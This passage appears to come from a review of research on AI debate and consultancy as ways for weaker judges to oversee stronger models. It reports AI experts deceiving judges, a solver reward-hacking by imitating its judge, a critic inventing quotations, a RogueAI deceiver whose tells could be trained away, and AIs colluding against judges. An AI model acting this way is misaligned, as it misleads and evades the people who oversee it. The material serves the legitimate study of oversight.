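The advantage of debate disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 80% of consultancies and 78% of debates. GPT-4 was a poor liar as a consultant, and judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that one clumsy lie can expose a dishonest consultant, while an honest one may never fully remove the judge's doubts.

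*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories with more persuasive AI experts. GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and a model picked the one most likely to convince a judge.

| Judge | No expert | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

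Making consultants more persuasive made model judges less accurate, because the consultants improved most at defending wrong answers. But judges became more accurate when debaters were made more persuasive, because the debater with the right answer gained more than its opponent. The difference matters because training rewards a model for convincing the judge.

Khan and colleagues also read the transcripts of every mistake the human judges made. In 74% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge could not extract the key evidence. A judge who asks for evidence against the expert's answer and gets none cannot tell whether none exists or the expert is hiding it.

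Certified quotes, which the experts could select but not make up, accounted for part of the success in both arrangements. Compared with having both quotes and arguments, model judges did worse with only the arguments and better with only the quotes.

### What the judge's own questions add

Comparing consultancy with debate does not show how much the questions help, because the number of experts changes too. Khan and colleagues came closer to separating the two effects by testing both consultancy and debate in a static version, where a person only read the transcript and decided, and in an interactive version.

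| Arrangement | Who asked the questions |
|---|---|
| Static debate | Nobody |
| Interactive debate | The human judge |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Interactive consultancy | The human judge |

Human judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debate. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since judges who can ask questions can direct the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. Model judges did slightly worse when a model questioned the debaters. In consultancy, human judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions, but both included questions, either the judge's own or GPT-4-Turbo's. This result suggests that the two sources of questions worked about equally well, but it does not show how people would have done without questions.

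Model judges became more accurate as the number of consultancy rounds increased to six. Consultants became less persuasive over time whether they were right or wrong, and Khan and colleagues suspect that asking questions made the judge less inclined to agree. But each round also brought new arguments and quotes, so the gain in accuracy may not have come from the questions.

Other experiments with model judges found no benefit. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, cut both consultancy and debate from three turns to one and saw no significant change in accuracy. In preliminary tests for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal let a judge ask questions between rounds. The questions had no significant effect either, so they left them out of their main experiments.

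Questions could still help judges despite these results. A small test can miss a modest benefit, and in debate a rival may already have raised whatever the judge would have asked. None of these experiments compared human judges who questioned a single expert with human judges who only listened to the same expert, which is the comparison that matters most for someone using a chatbot. The transcripts suggest that the benefit might be small because the most useful question is often about a passage the judge doesn't know exists.

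### Experts who have to defend a falsehood

Consultancy with assigned answers is a poor model of ordinary AI use, because the expert argues for the wrong answer half the time, while a chatbot is wrong much less often on most subjects. Kenton and colleagues admit that this probably makes consultancy easy for debate to beat.

Michael and colleagues chose the design as a worst case of what training on human approval might produce. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how judges' biases affect oversight, similarly describes consultancy as a situation that may bring out automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

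*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) argues for letting the AI choose its answer, even if it might be scheming against its overseers, provided developers train it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. This training gives the AI a reason to choose the truth only when the truth is easier to defend than any falsehood.

Kenton and colleagues tested the idea by reusing their transcripts. They kept only the consultancies in which the expert model was assigned the answer it would have given if asked directly. They did the same for debate, with one debater defending its preferred answer and the other opposing it. Judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate on reading questions, and about equally accurate in both on the other tasks.

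Judges in open consultancy believed the expert about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they caught many more wrong answers but also rejected slightly more right ones. Some invented figures show how these differences can disappear in an overall accuracy score.

| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 75% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 20% | 55% |
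| Accuracy if half the answers are wrong | 50% | 65% |
| Accuracy if a tenth are wrong | 74% | 73% |

When the expert is right 90% of the time, judges are slightly more accurate with consultancy than with debate, even though in consultancy they miss four wrong answers in five. A judge who accepted every answer would be 90% accurate, better than with either method, but would catch no errors. Letting the expert choose its answer therefore makes the accuracy figure more realistic but doesn't make the judge better at questioning.

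A commenter on the Alignment Forum post about the study, also titled *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, was not surprised that open consultancy did badly when the expert believed something false. The commenter sees open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes, so it cannot be expected to catch an honest misconception like the one behind the asthma advice.

### When a critic helps

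In the story experiments, the experts had information that the judge lacked. A second expert may be less useful if the judge can see everything but reasons less well. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine sets of questions they tested, which included mathematics, logic and science. But on questions with no hidden text, weaker judges did little or no better after a debate than when they answered alone.

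Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for when a second expert does help. In their version, a proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic then says whether it agrees, and may argue for or against the solution. The judge, a weaker model, sees the problem and decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic.

Their score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones, so a judge who approves everything does badly. The last column of the table shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done some checking of their own.

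| Experts / judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Judges who checked: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
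| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked less when it had a critic, and often just summarised the disagreement. Because both conditions failed together and there were only five pairs, the experiment cannot show how much each condition matters.

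Most of the benefit came from catching errors. In the three successful pairs, the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge's rejection rate for right ones stayed about the same. The critic could point to something specific, such as an input on which the program failed. A proposer's explanation on its own made the judge more willing to approve both right and wrong solutions.

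Nearly all of the critic's benefit came from its opening statement. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, judges reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases, with no measurable loss of accuracy. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic did not bring judges up to the accuracy they reached with a critic, so they seem to have needed someone to check the answer rather than another advocate.

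For someone using a chatbot, this suggests asking another AI once whether the answer is right, then checking the reason it gives. That reason is much easier to check for a program than for medical advice. A judge can work through the input that supposedly breaks the program, but the patient with asthma can't easily test what a critic tells him about carbon dioxide in his blood.

The two experts can also cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), they work through their disagreement step by step, and the judge reads the result. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while stronger judges did 2.8% and 3.7% worse. The paper suggests that weak judges find it easier to check an agreement than to decide who is right in a sophisticated argument, while stronger judges learn from the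 conflict. However, cooperation gives little protection if both experts make the same mistake.

### People who already have an opinion

People who ask about health or science often have a reason to prefer one answer beforehand, unlike the judges in the story experiments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 assess factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Participants tended to hold a belief more strongly, whether it was true or false, after a consultant agreed with it, and they often resisted a consultant who disagreed.

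*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten less familiar scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. About half of the participants started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. They then chose between two narrower statements, for example that American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for such aircraft or that it had supported exploratory research.

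The table compares the final accuracy of human judges across these studies, with their accuracy beforehand in brackets where the researchers measured it.

| Study | Experts | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | AI models | 60.0% (61.4%) | 70.1% (63.2%) |
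| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8% (51.3%) | 57.6% (41.3%) |

Debate leads by nine or ten points in every row except the one with GPT-4, whose arguments were the weakest. The results are fairly consistent for studies with such different subjects, though the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Carro and colleagues found a significant improvement after debate, but the people who read debates had started ten points below the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve. They were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate. Unlike the story judges, they had no source text that software could check quotes against.

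Model judges' accuracy showed mixed results on the same topics. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no starting belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy after both debate and consultancy, but only the loss after consultancy was statistically significant. Weaker models may therefore be unreliable substitutes for people in these experiments.

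Judges can make fewer mistakes by leaving some questions undecided, as Bowman's standard allows. In Khan and colleagues' static debates, discarding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. Carro and colleagues also found that more confident verdicts were more accurate, but their judges reached only 74% accuracy at that threshold. Confidence was a much better guide in Khan's debates, where judges had certified quotes to rely on.

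### Questioning two suspects

In a debate, the experts answer each other. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested a game in which neither expert saw what the other had said, so the judge had to compare their answers without their help. Visitors to an Italian science festival played detective, putting up to four questions to each of two AI agents, both running on GPT-4.1. One agent was allowed to deceive them about a fictional crime, such as sending an offensive email from the festival's account, and the other was instructed to tell the truth.

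Players found the deceiver in 235 of 415 completed games (56.6%), only a little better than guessing. Those who asked all eight questions did no better, at 56.4%.

In about two-thirds of games, players asked both agents much the same questions, as a police officer might with two suspects, but this made no significant difference to how often they were right. Players who referred to specific facts in the case, such as the time of the email, were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the rest. Both agents knew those facts, so the deceiver could fit its story around them. Players who accused an agent directly were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who did not. Candussio and colleagues suggest that these players had already made up their minds, and that the accusation gave the agent a chance to deny it convincingly. But players may also have turned to accusations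 when they found a game difficult.

A few players tried a question from a well-known riddle about two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. The solution is to ask one guard what the other would say. This works in the riddle because the liar has to lie every time, but the deceptive agent could tell the truth whenever that was more convincing.

The players missed some clues in the agents' style. The deceiver answered with a question three times as often as the honest agent, and used words such as "perhaps" and "probably" in 30% of its answers, compared with 17%. A simple statistical model that used only such features and the length of the answers identified the deceiver in 75.6% of games. The researchers had trained it on other games in which they knew who was lying, an advantage the players did not have. A developer could also train an agent to avoid these habits.

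Having two respondents therefore did not help much by itself. The players had no file of evidence, and the honest agent never heard the deceiver's lies, so it could not expose them. In a debate, the honest expert can answer a false claim as soon as the other side makes it.

### When the expert is much stronger

An expert trained against a judge may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. In one version, the judge read only the solution. In the other, it also read an objection from a critic, which trained alongside the solver and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge asked no questions in either version.

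Without the critic, the solver learned to insert remarks that imitated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training. Its rewards kept rising even as its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With the critic, the judge's verdicts remained a good guide to which answers were right, and the solver stayed close to its peak accuracy of 74.7%.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge, which favoured long arguments. With no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning, the critic often invented quotations and the judge accepted them. Letting the solver reply helped considerably with this weaker judge, though it made no difference with the normal one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's finding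 that rebuttals add nothing may therefore hold only when the judge can check the first objection for itself.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability between the two sides grows. They had language models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. They measured ability with Elo ratings, under which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven. They also calculated the chance of success when a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still, until the chain covers a gap of 400 points in general ability.

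| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out in discussion which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The chance of success falls further as the system at the end of the chain becomes stronger. Debate has the best result, but comparing it with the other games is unfair because a judge choosing between two answers would be right half the time by guessing. More encouragingly, on one set of factual questions, more capable judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. On another set, neither side's performance changed much with ability.

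None of the four games is a consultancy, so these figures do not show how quickly questioning a single expert would fail as the gap widened. The figures also apply only if the debaters really oppose each other. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced AIs might cooperate to deceive the judge, in which case a second expert would not protect her.
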